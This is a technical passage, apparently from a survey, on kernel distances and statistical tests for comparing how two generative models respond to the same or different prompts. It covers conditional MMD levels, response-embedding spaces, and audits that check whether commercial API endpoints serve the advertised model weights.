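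For η = 1, ‖Λ‖² is a squared MMD with the squared joint kernel, by the identity derived earlier for outputs alone. The method is therefore close to *MMD Guidance* (2026), which steers diffusion models with an MMD based on the unsquared joint kernel. In both methods, the prompt kernel controls how strongly each reference image affects a generated one. An image generated for "a harbour at dusk" moves mainly towards reference images with similar prompts and hardly at all towards portraits.

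PromptSplit steered SDXL towards 100 reference images for each of several painting styles, and judged from sample images that the steered outputs matched the references better. It did not measure the improvement. The experiment also does not test whether the eigenvectors identify differences correctly, because the correction uses only the norm.

### Rare prompts, chance differences and the choice of test model

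The eigenvalues weight each difference between the models by how often its prompts occur. If two models disagree completely on a type of prompt that makes up 1% of the list, the eigenvalue is at most about 0.01. If one model shows women in 60% of its images and the other in 55% for a type that makes up 40% of the list, the eigenvalue is 0.02, so this small difference ranks above the complete disagreement. In the comparison with 20,000 questions, a separate topic with 20 questions cannot have an eigenvalue above 0.001, however different the answers are.

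This ranking is useful for finding what most affects typical use, but not for finding the prompts on which two models differ most. To find those prompts, one can include equal numbers of prompts of each type if the types are known in advance. Otherwise, one can divide each prompt group's contribution to the eigenvalue by its share of the prompts, but the result is noisy for small groups.

PromptSplit also has no significance level, although chance can produce sizeable eigenvalues, as in the prompt-free case. If a model shows women in half of its "nurse" images, the share of women in two samples of 500 images will differ by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Comparing two samples from the test model, on the same prompts, gives a rough idea of how large the eigenvalues that arise by chance are. Eigenvalues of similar size between two different models are not evidence that the models differ.

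Finally, the positive eigenvalues show only what the test model produces more often than the reference model. Suppose that one third of the prompts ask for an American city. The test model names ten cities equally often, and the reference model always names one of these ten. With an ideal kernel, the test model's excess consists of nine modes with eigenvalues of 0.033, which are easy to miss among other differences. The reference model's excess is a single mode of magnitude 0.3. For η = 1, this mode appears as a negative eigenvalue of the same operator, so examining both ends of the spectrum is enough to find it. For η > 1, C_Q − ηC_P is not the negative of C_P − ηC_Q, so finding the reference model's excess requires a second run with the models exchanged.

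## Three levels of distance between conditional distributions

PromptSplit's eigenvalues depend on how often each prompt occurs and how similar it is to the others. The conditional MMD, which summarises in one number how differently two models respond to the same prompts, lets the user choose this weighting. Moskvichev and colleagues present it as a family of kernel distances, one for each level s ≥ 0. Level 0 ignores how often prompts occur, level 1 averages over prompts, and level 2 compares prompt-output pairs, as PromptSplit does.

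### The average output for one prompt

The conditional mean embedding of the test model at prompt t is the average feature vector of its outputs for that prompt:

μ_P(t) = E[φ_X(X) | t].

In the swap example, model A's embedding is φ_X(w) at "nurse" and φ_X(m) at "judge". The distance ‖μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t)‖ is the MMD between the two models' outputs for t.

The conditional mean operator M_P is a linear map that takes the features of any prompt to the average features of its outputs:

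M_P φ_T(t) = μ_P(t).

If every prompt and every output has its own coordinate, M_P is a table of conditional probabilities. For the earlier model that shows women for 90% of "nurse" prompts and 30% of "judge" prompts, it is:

```
           nurse   judge
woman       0.9     0.3
man         0.1     0.7
```

Such a linear map does not always exist. The usual definition, which the Scendi score uses as its regression map, is M_P = C_XT C⁻¹, where C_XT is the average of φ_X(X)φ_T(T)ᵀ and C is the covariance operator of the prompts. Park and Muandet (2020), in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*, object that C may have no inverse. The definition also requires the expected value of every output feature, as a function of the prompt, to belong to the prompt kernel's function space. Both conditions can fail for a Gaussian kernel. Park and Muandet instead define μ_P(t)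 directly as a conditional expectation, which requires only that the output feature vectors have a finite average length. This is enough for level 1, but level 0 needs M_P itself.

### Why estimation needs regression

If a prompt occurs only once, the only direct estimate of its conditional mean embedding is the feature vector of a single output. Suppose two models each draw a woman or a man with equal probability for the prompt "nurse". The true distance between them is zero, but their single portraits differ half the time, so the estimated squared distance averages 1.

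Similar prompts can reduce this noise. Park and Muandet treat the estimation as a regression with prompts as inputs and output feature vectors as targets. Ridge regression chooses the operator M that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ_X(xᵢ) − Mφ_T(tᵢ)‖² + λ‖M‖²,

where the penalty λ > 0 discourages steep changes between similar prompts. The solution is a weighted sum of the observed outputs:

μ̂_P(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ(t)φ_X(xᵢ), with w(t) = (K_T + nλI)⁻¹k_t.

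Here K_T is the kernel matrix of the n prompts, and k_t lists the kernel values between t and each of them.

Take one portrait per prompt from model A, a kernel value of ρ = 0.9 between "nurse" and "judge", and λ = 0.05. For "nurse", the weights are

```
  1.1   0.9   ⁻¹     1          0.725
                  ·        =
  0.9   1.1         0.9         0.225
```

The estimate is therefore 0.725φ_X(w) + 0.225φ_X(m), although model A never shows a man for "nurse". Model B's weights are reversed, so the estimated squared distance between the two models is 0.5 instead of 2.

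More portraits for the same two prompts would not help unless λ also fell. Even with unlimited data, ridge regression multiplies the part of the operator along each eigenvector of C by σ/(σ + λ), where σ is the eigenvalue. The direction that separates "nurse" from "judge" has eigenvalue (1 − ρ)/2 = 0.05, so λ = 0.05 halves the difference along it. Moskvichev and colleagues give λ = n^(−1/4) as a typical choice, which is 0.1 for 10,000 samples and falls to 0.05 only at 160,000. Opposite differences on similar prompts are therefore hard to estimate at all three levels.

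The regression also requires inverting an n × n matrix, which takes on the order of n³ steps. With D explicit prompt features, the number of steps falls to about nD² + D³.

### One formula for every level

Let Δ = M_P − M_Q be the difference between the two operators and Δ* its adjoint, which for matrices is the transpose. Suppose for now that both models receive prompts from the same distribution. Level 0 is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm of the difference:

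‖Δ‖² = Tr(Δ*Δ).

Level 1 averages the squared distance between the conditional mean embeddings over prompts:

E‖μ_P(T) − μ_Q(T)‖² = E‖Δφ_T(T)‖² = E[Tr(Δ*Δφ_T(T)φ_T(T)ᵀ)] = Tr(Δ*ΔC).

Level 2 is the MMD between prompt-output pairs. The mean embedding of the pairs, written as a matrix, is E[φ_X(X)φ_T(T)ᵀ]. Averaging over the outputs for each prompt first turns φ_X(X) into M_Pφ_T(T), so the matrix equals M_P C. The squared distance is then

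‖ΔC‖² = Tr(CΔ*ΔC) = Tr(Δ*ΔC²).

All three fit the same formula. If σᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of C, the squared conditional MMD at level s is

Tr(Δ*ΔCˢ) = Σᵢ σᵢˢ‖Δvᵢ‖².

The level need not be a whole number. A higher level gives less weight to differences along directions in which the prompts vary little.

The formula is easiest to read when different prompts have a kernel value of 0. The eigenvalues of C are then the prompt frequencies π(t), and the squared distance is the sum of π(t)ˢ‖μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t)‖² over all prompts. An example by Moskvichev and colleagues shows how much the level matters. In terms of prompts, it has three, with frequencies of 30%, 60% and 10%, and two possible outputs. The target model gives the first output with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The table shows the squared distances of three candidate models from it:

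| Candidate | Probabilities of the first output | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.0092 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.0026 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

A different candidate scores best at each level. The first candidate, which is slightly wrong on every prompt, scores best at level 0, while the third, which is badly wrong only on the rarest prompt, scores best at level 2.

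The number of prompts also affects the scale of the distances. If two models differ by the same squared distance g² on each of N equally frequent, unrelated prompts, the squared distances at the three levels are Ng², g² and g²/N. Only level 1 distances are comparable between prompt lists of different lengths.

### The swap example at each level

For models A and B, let d = φ_X(w) − φ_X(m), which has squared length 2. The operator Δ has to send the features of "nurse" to d and those of "judge" to −d. It is

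Δ = d(φ_T(nurse) − φ_T(judge))ᵀ/(1 − ρ).

The vector φ_T(nurse) − φ_T(judge) has squared length 2(1 − ρ), so ‖Δ‖² = 4/(1 − ρ). It is also an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue (1 − ρ)/2, so each further level multiplies the squared distance by this number. The squared distances at levels 0, 1 and 2 are therefore

4/(1 − ρ), 2 and 1 − ρ.

If instead one model always shows a woman and the other always a man, the difference is the same for both prompts. The same calculation gives 4/(1 + ρ), 2 and 1 + ρ. The next table compares the two cases at ρ = 0.9. Its last row is for the earlier pair of models, where one shows a woman 90% and 30% of the time and the other 60% and 50%.

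| Difference between the models | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite for the two prompts (the swap) | 40 | 2 | 0.1 |
| The same for both prompts | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Partly opposite | 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.011 |

Level 0 magnifies opposite differences on similar prompts, because a linear map has to be steep to send two nearby vectors to opposite ones. It suits an investigator looking for models that react differently to small changes in wording, but it also magnifies estimation errors along the same directions. Level 2 shrinks these differences, because it partly pools similar prompts. In the last row, the models' small common shift towards women accounts for 4% of the squared distance at level 1 and 43% at level 2. The exact level 1 distance does not depend on the prompt kernel, though its ridge estimate does.

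### Inequalities and assumptions

If k_T(t, t) = 1 for every prompt, the squared distance never increases from level 0 to level 1 or from level 1 to level 2. Moskvichev and colleagues prove a tighter bound. For s ≥ s′, the squared distance at level s is at most σ_max^(s − s′) times that at level s′, where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of C. A model that converges to another at level 0 therefore also converges at levels 1 and 2. The reverse need not hold. In the swap example, as ρ approaches 1, the squared distance goes to zero at level 2, stays at 2 at level 1 and grows without limit at level 0.

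The exact distance is zero only if the two models respond alike to almost every prompt. This guarantee rests on five assumptions:

1. The prompts cover the whole prompt space under study, and no set of prompts occurs for one model but never for the other.
2. Each model has a well-defined distribution of outputs for each prompt.
3. The prompt kernel is continuous and bounded.
4. The output kernel is characteristic, and the average similarity of an output to itself is finite.
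5. The expected value of every output feature changes smoothly with the prompt, relative to the prompt kernel and the distribution of prompts.

Gaussian kernels satisfy the third and fourth assumptions, and any model that one can run on a given prompt satisfies the second. The fifth is demanding, and Moskvichev and colleagues concede that it may be difficult to check. A model that starts refusing requests at a sharp boundary in the embedding space violates it for a Gaussian kernel, because that kernel's functions have no jumps. The assumption does hold with this kernel on a finite list of prompts with distinct embeddings, but abrupt changes can still make the level 0 distance very large.

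### PromptSplit as a level 2 distance

For matched prompts and η = 1, the squared norm ‖Λ‖² of PromptSplit's operator is the squared MMD with kernel k_T²k_X², the square of the joint kernel. It is therefore a squared level 2 distance with both kernels squared. In the swap example, squaring the prompt kernel replaces ρ with ρ², so the squared distance becomes 1 − ρ². This matches the eigenvalues, two of which are ½√(1 − ρ²) and two −½√(1 − ρ²), because their squares add up to 1 − ρ².

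At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.19, compared with 0.1 for the unsquared kernels and 2 at level 1. PromptSplit also shares level 2's practical advantage. With matched prompts, the estimate needs only averages of kernel values, with no regression or λ.

### When the two models receive different prompts

Moskvichev and colleagues compare the models on a common mixture of prompts, aπ_P + (1 − a)π_Q, where π_P is the test model's prompt distribution, π_Q is the reference model's, and a is between 0 and 1. Level 1 averages over this mixture, and level 2 pairs both models' responses with prompts from it. The conditional MMD is therefore zero at every level for the two services that run model A with 70% and 30% "nurse" prompts, whereas the joint operator has eigenvalues of ±0.4.

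The choice of a determines which prompts count most at levels 1 and 2, but does not affect the exact level 0 distance. In one simulation with 40 samples from one source and 160 from the other, putting more weight on the smaller sample's prompts made a test at levels 1 and 2 more powerful.

The comparison also requires overlap, meaning that every prompt in the mixture could have gone to either model. The propensity e(t) is the probability that a record with prompt t, drawn from the mixture, came from the test model. In the two-services example, with a = ½, it is 0.7 for "nurse" and 0.3 for "judge". If one service received only "nurse" prompts and the other only "judge" prompts, the propensities would be 1 and 0, and the logs would contain no evidence of how the services compare on either prompt.

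With overlap, the doubly robust estimator combines a model of the outputs with a model of the propensity. Its steps are:

1. Fit the conditional mean embeddings μ̂_P and μ̂_Q and the propensity ê on one part of the data.
2. For each record in the other part, let zᵢ be 1 if it came from the test model and 0 otherwise, and compute the pseudo-outcome
 ψᵢ = μ̂_P(tᵢ) + (zᵢ/ê(tᵢ))(φ_X(xᵢ) − μ̂_P(tᵢ)) − μ̂_Q(tᵢ) − ((1 − zᵢ)/(1 − ê(tᵢ)))(φ_X(xᵢ) − μ̂_Q(tᵢ)).
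3. Regress the pseudo-outcomes on the prompt features to obtain a single estimate of Δ.
4. Insert this estimate into Tr(Δ*ΔCˢ).

The fraction zᵢ/ê(tᵢ) corrects the regression's error. The average of the test model's part of ψ for a prompt t differs from μ_P(t) by

(e(t)/ê(t) − 1)(μ_P(t) − μ̂_P(t)),

which is zero if either the propensity or the conditional mean embedding is correct. Suppose that the test model shows women for 90% of "nurse" prompts but the regression gives 70%, and that the propensity is 0.7 but the estimate is 0.6. The corrected share is 0.7 + (0.7/0.6)·0.2 = 0.933, so the error falls from 20 percentage points to about 3.

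For the whole operator, the proof requires the product of the two errors to shrink faster than λ. This is stronger than the usual condition, which requires only that either the propensity model or the outcome model be consistent. If the two generative models receive the same prompts equally often, the propensity is known to be ½ for every prompt. Even then, the doubly robust estimator can help, because it needs only the difference between the two models to vary smoothly with the prompt, even if each model's responses do not.

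### Simulations of the levels

Moskvichev and colleagues compared the levels of distance mostly on simulated data, where one number, x, replaced the prompt and another replaced the output. They measured how often a test at the 5% significance level detected a difference, usually in 200 trials with 100 samples from each source.

One experiment compared the curves exp(−x²/2)·sin(2x) and x, with added noise, and varied the mean of x from −1 to 1. The curves are close together near zero and far apart at x = 2. Levels 1 and 2 lost power when the mean was near zero, because few samples fell where the curves differ most, while level 0 was more stable. As the number of dimensions and the noise increased, the order reversed, and level 2 lost power most slowly.

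Another experiment started from the curve sin(πx), with x between 0 and 1 and mostly near the middle. In one setting, the second source moved gradually towards the line 3x − 0.5, which lies below the curve for x < 0.5 and above it for x > 0.5. Levels 0 and 0.5 had the most power, and power fell steadily at higher levels. In the other setting, the second source moved towards the constant 0.5, which lies below the curve for about 96% of the values of x. Level 0 had the least power, and power rose up to level 1.5 before levelling off. These results match the swap example, where lower levels emphasise opposite differences and higher levels emphasise common ones.

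The doubly robust experiment used the curves cos(4πx) + x²/2 and cos(4πx), with different distributions of x for the two sources. The kernel for x could represent only quadratic functions, so it could fit neither curve, but it could fit their difference, x²/2. With 500 samples per source, the doubly robust estimate of this difference was visibly closer to the truth than the ordinary estimate. Its error at level 1 was also lower over 100 trials. The test's power rose much faster with the doubly robust estimator at levels 1 and 2, but both estimators did poorly at level 0.

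The only experiment on real data used the MNIST digits, with the digit as the prompt and the image as the output. One source favoured low digits and brighter images. The test's power approached 100% as the samples grew, with no visible difference between the levels. The similarity is unsurprising because the kernel treated different digits as unrelated and the images of every digit changed in the same direction, so the differences could not cancel out. None of the experiments used a modern generative model, so they do not show which level works best on real prompts.

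### The data kernel perspective space

A separate line of work has arrived at a level 1 distance for comparing many language models at once. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, send the same m queries to every model and embed the responses. They then average the r responses that a model gives to each query. If aⱼ and bⱼ are two models' average vectors for query j, the distance between the models is

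D = (1/m)·√(Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖²).

Multidimensional scaling then assigns each model a point in a low-dimensional space, so that the distances between the points approximate these values.

With equally frequent prompts and the linear kernel ⟨x, y⟩ on response embeddings, the squared level 1 distance is (1/m)Σⱼ‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖², so D is the level 1 distance divided by √m. For a fixed list of queries, this factor only rescales the map. But if m grows and the embeddings are bounded, as the theory assumes, D tends to zero for every pair of models. Dividing by √m instead of m in the definition of D would avoid this.

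The linear kernel also limits the method to detecting differences between mean embeddings. If one model picks between two responses with equal probability, and another always gives a response whose embedding is halfway between theirs, the two models have the same mean embedding and the distance between them is zero. Helm and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest more expressive distances. A Gaussian kernel on the outputs would give one such distance.

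The method reduces noise by repeating each query r times, rather than by borrowing from similar prompts. Two copies of a model that picks a woman or a man at random have an average squared level 1 distance of 1/r, however many queries they answer. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, therefore require that the average variance of the responses, divided by r, go to zero. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) objects that collecting so many responses would be unrealistically expensive. Models that always give the same response to a query need only one response per query.

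Helm and colleagues used one response per query and tested whether a model's position predicts its other properties. They fine-tuned 50 versions of Llama 2, 25 of them partly on questions about politics and government, which stood in for sensitive data. They then used a classifier to identify these 25 from the models' positions. Ten queries about politics worked about as well as 50 on unrelated topics. With ten queries about politics, the classifier's score correlated with the amount of sensitive training data (Kendall's τ = 0.42), but with ten unrelated queries it did not (0.08). A level 1 distance depends heavily on which prompts the investigator includes.

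In a second experiment, with 58 language models, a model's toxicity and bias were predicted from those of its nearest neighbour in the space. Given enough queries, this prediction was more accurate than using the average of all models or the average of the models related to it by fine-tuning or merging.

Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, used the positions to predict benchmark scores from a few queries. They left out all models from the target model's family when fitting the prediction. The table gives the mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1. "Sample" is the model's score on the few queries alone, and "space" is the prediction from the model's position.

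| Benchmark | Average of other models | Sample, 1 query | Space, 1 query | Sample, 64 queries | Space, 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 0.093 | 0.462 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| MedQA | 0.131 | 0.429 | 0.117 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| WMT-14 | 0.049 | 0.144 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| MATH | 0.234 | 0.353 | 0.147 | 0.039 | 0.070 |

With one query, the position does much better than the sample score, partly because the sample score is so poor. On LegalBench, the position is hardly better than guessing the average of the other models. On MATH, it is substantially better than guessing the average, but with 64 queries the sample score is better than the position.

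### Models that answered different queries

This method requires every model to answer the same queries. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, remove the requirement with a joint kernel. They define the affinity of two models as

A(P, Q) = Σᵢⱼ k_T(tᵢ, t′ⱼ)k_X(xᵢ, yⱼ) / Σᵢⱼ k_T(tᵢ, t′ⱼ)

and the squared distance as A(P, P) + A(Q, Q) − 2A(P, Q). If both models answer the same list, this is the squared level 2 distance divided by the average prompt kernel value. A kernel that is 1 for identical prompts and 0 otherwise turns it into level 1, the earlier method. In the swap example the squared distance is 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which falls from 2 at ρ = 0 to 0.105 at ρ = 0.9.

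The affinity does not correct for different mixes of prompts. For the two services that both run model A, the squared distance at ρ = 0.9 is 0.32, three times the squared distance between models A and B when they answer the same prompts. The conditional MMD avoids this by estimating each model's responses before comparing them on a common mix of prompts.

The joint kernel nevertheless helped predict scores. On 18 tasks with 93 models, each answering its own random queries, its mean absolute error with one query per task was 0.137, compared with 0.171 for the earlier method and 0.292 for the sample score. With eight queries, the sample score had the lowest error, at 0.092 compared with 0.109 for the joint kernel. On a second collection of 16 tasks and 45 models, the joint kernel had the lowest error with both one query (0.070) and eight (0.060). The queries for each task came from the same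 pool for every model, so these experiments did not test models that receive systematically different prompts.

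## Testing whether two models answer the same prompts alike

Because an estimated distance between two models is almost never zero, deciding whether they respond alike takes a test. The null hypothesis is

P(x | t) = Q(x | t) for almost every prompt t.

"Almost every" allows exceptions only among prompts that together have probability zero. On a finite list, the hypothesis covers every prompt that can occur.

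The choice of test depends on whether the data contain many outputs for each of a few prompts, one output from each model for each of many shared prompts, or separate logs in which the two models received different prompts.

### A few fixed prompts with many outputs each

Many companies offer the same language model through an API, an interface for sending requests over the internet. A provider can quantize the model, storing its weights at lower precision to save money, or watermark its text with a statistical pattern that makes it recognisable later. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) check for such changes by comparing the provider's outputs with outputs they generate themselves from the published weights.

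The test applies MMD to prompt-output pairs. The prompt kernel is 1 for identical prompts and 0 otherwise, so the test compares two outputs only if they answer the same prompt. With m equally frequent prompts, the squared MMD between the two models' distributions of pairs is 1/m times the squared MMD between their outputs to each prompt, averaged over prompts. The paper leaves out the factor 1/m, which does not affect the test.

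The output kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token, so "the red car" and "the blue car" score 2. Gao and colleagues call this the Hamming kernel. Its mean embedding records only how often each token occurs at each position, so the kernel is not characteristic. For example, if one model answers "red square" or "blue circle" with equal probability and another answers "red circle" or "blue square" with equal probability, their token frequencies match at each position, so the MMD is zero.

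A kernel that is 1 for identical completions and 0 otherwise would distinguish these models, but long completions are rarely identical, so a small sample may contain no matches. In the simulations by Gao and colleagues, the Hamming kernel needed the fewest samples for almost every kind of change.

They obtain p-values in two ways. If the reference model takes little compute to run, they draw many pairs of samples from it alone and count how often the squared MMD reaches the observed value. Otherwise they use a permutation test that shuffles prompt-output pairs between the two samples. This test works when each sample draws its prompts at random from the same list. If each model instead answers every prompt exactly ten times, the test should shuffle outputs only within each prompt. Shuffling across prompts might put 13 outputs for the "nurse" prompt in one group and 7 in the other, and such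 imbalances raise the squared MMD between the shuffled groups and can hide a real difference.

The main simulation used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of ten completions per prompt and up to 50 tokens per completion. At the 5% level, the median power against quantization and watermarking was 77.4%. The median conceals large differences between models:

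| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The last column gives the false alarm rate. For Gemma 2 with 8-bit weights, the test rejects no more often than for the unchanged model.

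Larger changes are easier to detect. After 42 steps of fine-tuning on computer code, the test already had more than 50% power on the Wikipedia prompts. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 language models with each other, the power was 100% except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

### The audit of commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies. Each endpoint served one of four Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. They counted both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of a model as faithful, and flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed significantly from those of both. They flagged 11 endpoints: four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate.

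The MMD also measures how large a deviation is. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the published weights, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. But a large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

The test can also reject when a provider has not changed the weights, because the result depends on everything that affects the output, including the sampling settings and the template that wraps each prompt. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between instances of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and attributes them to different inference software.

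The same paper shows how a provider can evade the test by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If a fraction q of the outputs comes from the substitute, the mean embedding moves by q times the full difference, so squared MMD falls to q² times its full value. At q = 0.2, it is 4% of the full value, and the test needs about 25 times as many samples for the same power. In the paper's experiment with a larger model, 20% substitution reduced the test's performance to chance.

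### Cheaper tests for model services

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one output per prompt from the service, but many from a reference model that they run themselves. *DiFR* gives 100 reference outputs per prompt as typical. The test works as follows:

1. Score each output by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, where rank 1 is the token that the reference model considers most probable.
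2. For each prompt, compute the fraction of reference outputs that score lower than the service's output, breaking ties at random.
3. Test whether these fractions, one per prompt, follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the reference model, its output is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, whatever the prompt. With the same number of API calls, this test had higher power than MMD in every setting tested, including Gemma 2 9B with 4-bit weights, on which the MMD test also did poorly in the table above. The prompts can be ordinary user requests, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise the audit and respond with the genuine model.

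However, the last step pools the fractions over all prompts, so opposite differences can cancel. If the service always ranks in the lower half for half of the prompts and in the upper half for the rest, the pooled fractions can still be uniform.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for changes in one service over time. To make small changes visible, they use prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose a small change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01 relative to the other's. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, but at a temperature of 0.01 it rises from 50% to 73%. If one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature hides the change, because the model gives the same token before and after it.

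To find such prompts, they send each random input three times at the lowest temperature and keep the inputs that produce different outputs. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most services. Later checks compare only single output tokens and cost one thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses outputs alone. An earlier test by Chauvin and colleagues can detect a single step of fine-tuning from one output token per request, but only if the service returns log probabilities.

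*AgentProv* (2026) offers the model four to six tools that do the same job and compares how often it picks each one. A system prompt can change a model's wording without changing its choice of tool, so this test should be less sensitive to harmless differences in setup, according to the paper. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies model equality testing to three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 produced significantly different outputs from the official models on two benchmarks. Failing to reject equality does not certify a service, according to the paper, because the test covers only the evaluated samples.

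### Many shared prompts with one output per model

Suppose both models answer the same n prompts once each, which gives triples (tᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ) of a prompt, the test model's output and the reference model's output. If the models respond alike and their outputs are independent given the prompt, the probability that the test model outputs x and the reference model outputs y is P(x | t)·P(y | t), which is also the probability of the reverse. If outputs for different prompts are also independent, swapping the two outputs for any set of prompts leaves the probability of the data unchanged.

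This gives an exact test. The test computes a statistic, then repeatedly swaps the two models' outputs for each prompt with probability one half and recomputes the statistic. The p-value is calculated as in a permutation test, and the false alarm rate is at most α for any number of prompts, any kernel and any embedding model.

Independence can fail if both models use the same random seed. Suppose each model draws a dog, a cat or a bird with equal probability, but the reference model always draws a cat when the test model draws a dog, a bird when the test model draws a cat, and a dog when the test model draws a bird. The two output distributions are equal, but swapping a dog from the test model with a cat from the reference model creates a pair that the models never produce, so the guarantee no longer holds. Using separate random seeds avoids the problem.

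The swaps control false alarms for any statistic, but the statistic determines which differences the test can find. The MMD between pooled outputs would still miss the exchange of women and men between nurses and judges. Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, use a statistic that compares the models' differences on similar prompts. For two triples, let

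H = k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y) = ⟨φ(x) − φ(y), φ(x′) − φ(y′)⟩.

The statistic pairs each prompt with its K nearest neighbours and averages H over all the pairs. If the models respond alike, the difference φ(x) − φ(y) for each prompt is due only to chance. The differences for two prompts are then independent and average to zero, so H also averages to zero. If the models differ in the same way on neighbouring prompts, H is positive on average. As the number of prompts grows, the statistic approaches the squared level 1 conditional MMD.

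Suppose models A and B from the swap example answer ten prompts that form five pairs of paraphrases, each pair about either nurses or judges. With K = 1 and a kernel value of 0 between the two portraits, H is 2 for every pair of paraphrases, so the statistic is 2, while the pooled difference may be close to zero. Swapping the outputs for one paraphrase but not the other reverses the sign of H. All five values stay positive in 1 in every 2⁵ = 32 swapped datasets, so the p-value is about 0.03. Swaps change only the signs, so the kernel values need to be computed only once.

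Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if the models respond alike, the statistic divided by an estimate of its standard deviation follows a normal distribution in large samples. This gives a threshold without swaps or any other resampling, and the computation grows only slightly faster than the number of prompts. Their theorem requires K to grow more slowly than n^(1/44), which is only 1.4 for a million prompts, so in practice the theorem applies to a fixed number of neighbours.

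Both versions control false alarms even if similar prompts receive dissimilar outputs, because when the models answer alike, H averages to zero for any pair of prompts. Similarity between the outputs affects only power, which falls if the models' differences change direction between neighbouring prompts, because positive and negative values of H then cancel.

If the reference model takes little compute to run, another version of the test can draw extra outputs from it to control false alarms exactly. For each prompt, the test fixes one reference output and checks whether pairing it with the test model's output gives a more extreme statistic than pairing it with other reference outputs. At the 5% level, 20 extra outputs per prompt are enough for the power to approach 100% as the number of prompts grows.

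Chatterjee and colleagues mainly tested the method on predictive models. One experiment checked whether an image classifier's probabilities matched the true frequencies of the labels. They drew a label from each predicted distribution and compared it with the true label, treating the predicted probabilities as the prompt. With 1,000 images of birds and cats, the test rejected a match in all 100 runs. After the researchers corrected the probabilities, it did so in 5–8% of runs. For cats and dogs, the rate after correction was 13–17%, possibly because some errors remained. In simulations with 100 observations, false alarm rates were between 3.2% and 6.6% at the 5% significance level.

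### Different prompts for each model

Logs from two services usually contain different prompts, so a test can't swap the two models' responses to the same prompt. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that no test can reliably compare the models in this case without further assumptions. When prompts have a continuous distribution, no prompt occurs twice. A test that gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for every pair of models that respond alike then has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given difference, however large the samples.

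Suppose that one log contains 1,000 prompts answered with women and the other contains 1,000 different prompts answered with men. Even then, a single model could have produced both logs if it reacts to tiny details of wording and the two groups of users happen to differ in exactly those details. A test that must allow for every such coincidence can never reject the hypothesis that the two models are the same. Real prompts are strings, so they can recur, but the same problem arises in logs where they almost never do.

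The result does not apply when both models answer the same prompts, or when the investigator draws two separate lists at random from the same source. In the second case, the coincidence would be extremely unlikely, and an ordinary permutation test on prompt-output pairs is exact.

When the sources differ, one remedy is to correct for the difference in prompts. Let r(t) = π_P(t)/π_Q(t) be the ratio of the two prompt frequencies. The models respond alike exactly if the reference model's prompt-output pairs, weighted by r(t), have the same distribution as the test model's pairs. Lee and colleagues insert these weights into the MMD:

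E[k(V, V′)] + E[r(T)r(T′)k(W, W′)] − 2E[r(T)k(V, W)],

where V and V′ are pairs from the test model, W and W′ are pairs from the reference model, and T and T′ are the prompts in W and W′. For the two services that both run model A, with 70% and 30% "nurse" prompts, the weights are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for "nurse" and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for "judge". They turn the second service's mix of prompts into 70% and 30%, and the MMD becomes zero.

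The test regains power if the ratio of the two prompt densities does not vary too wildly and can be estimated accurately. For the MMD version, the mean squared error of the estimate must shrink faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of samples used to estimate the ratio. This assumption rules out two user groups whose prompts differ only in minute details of wording, but it allows the models' responses to change abruptly with the prompt. Estimating the ratio also leaves less data for the test. Lee and colleagues use 80% of the sample to estimate the ratio and 20% for the test, and then rotate these roles.

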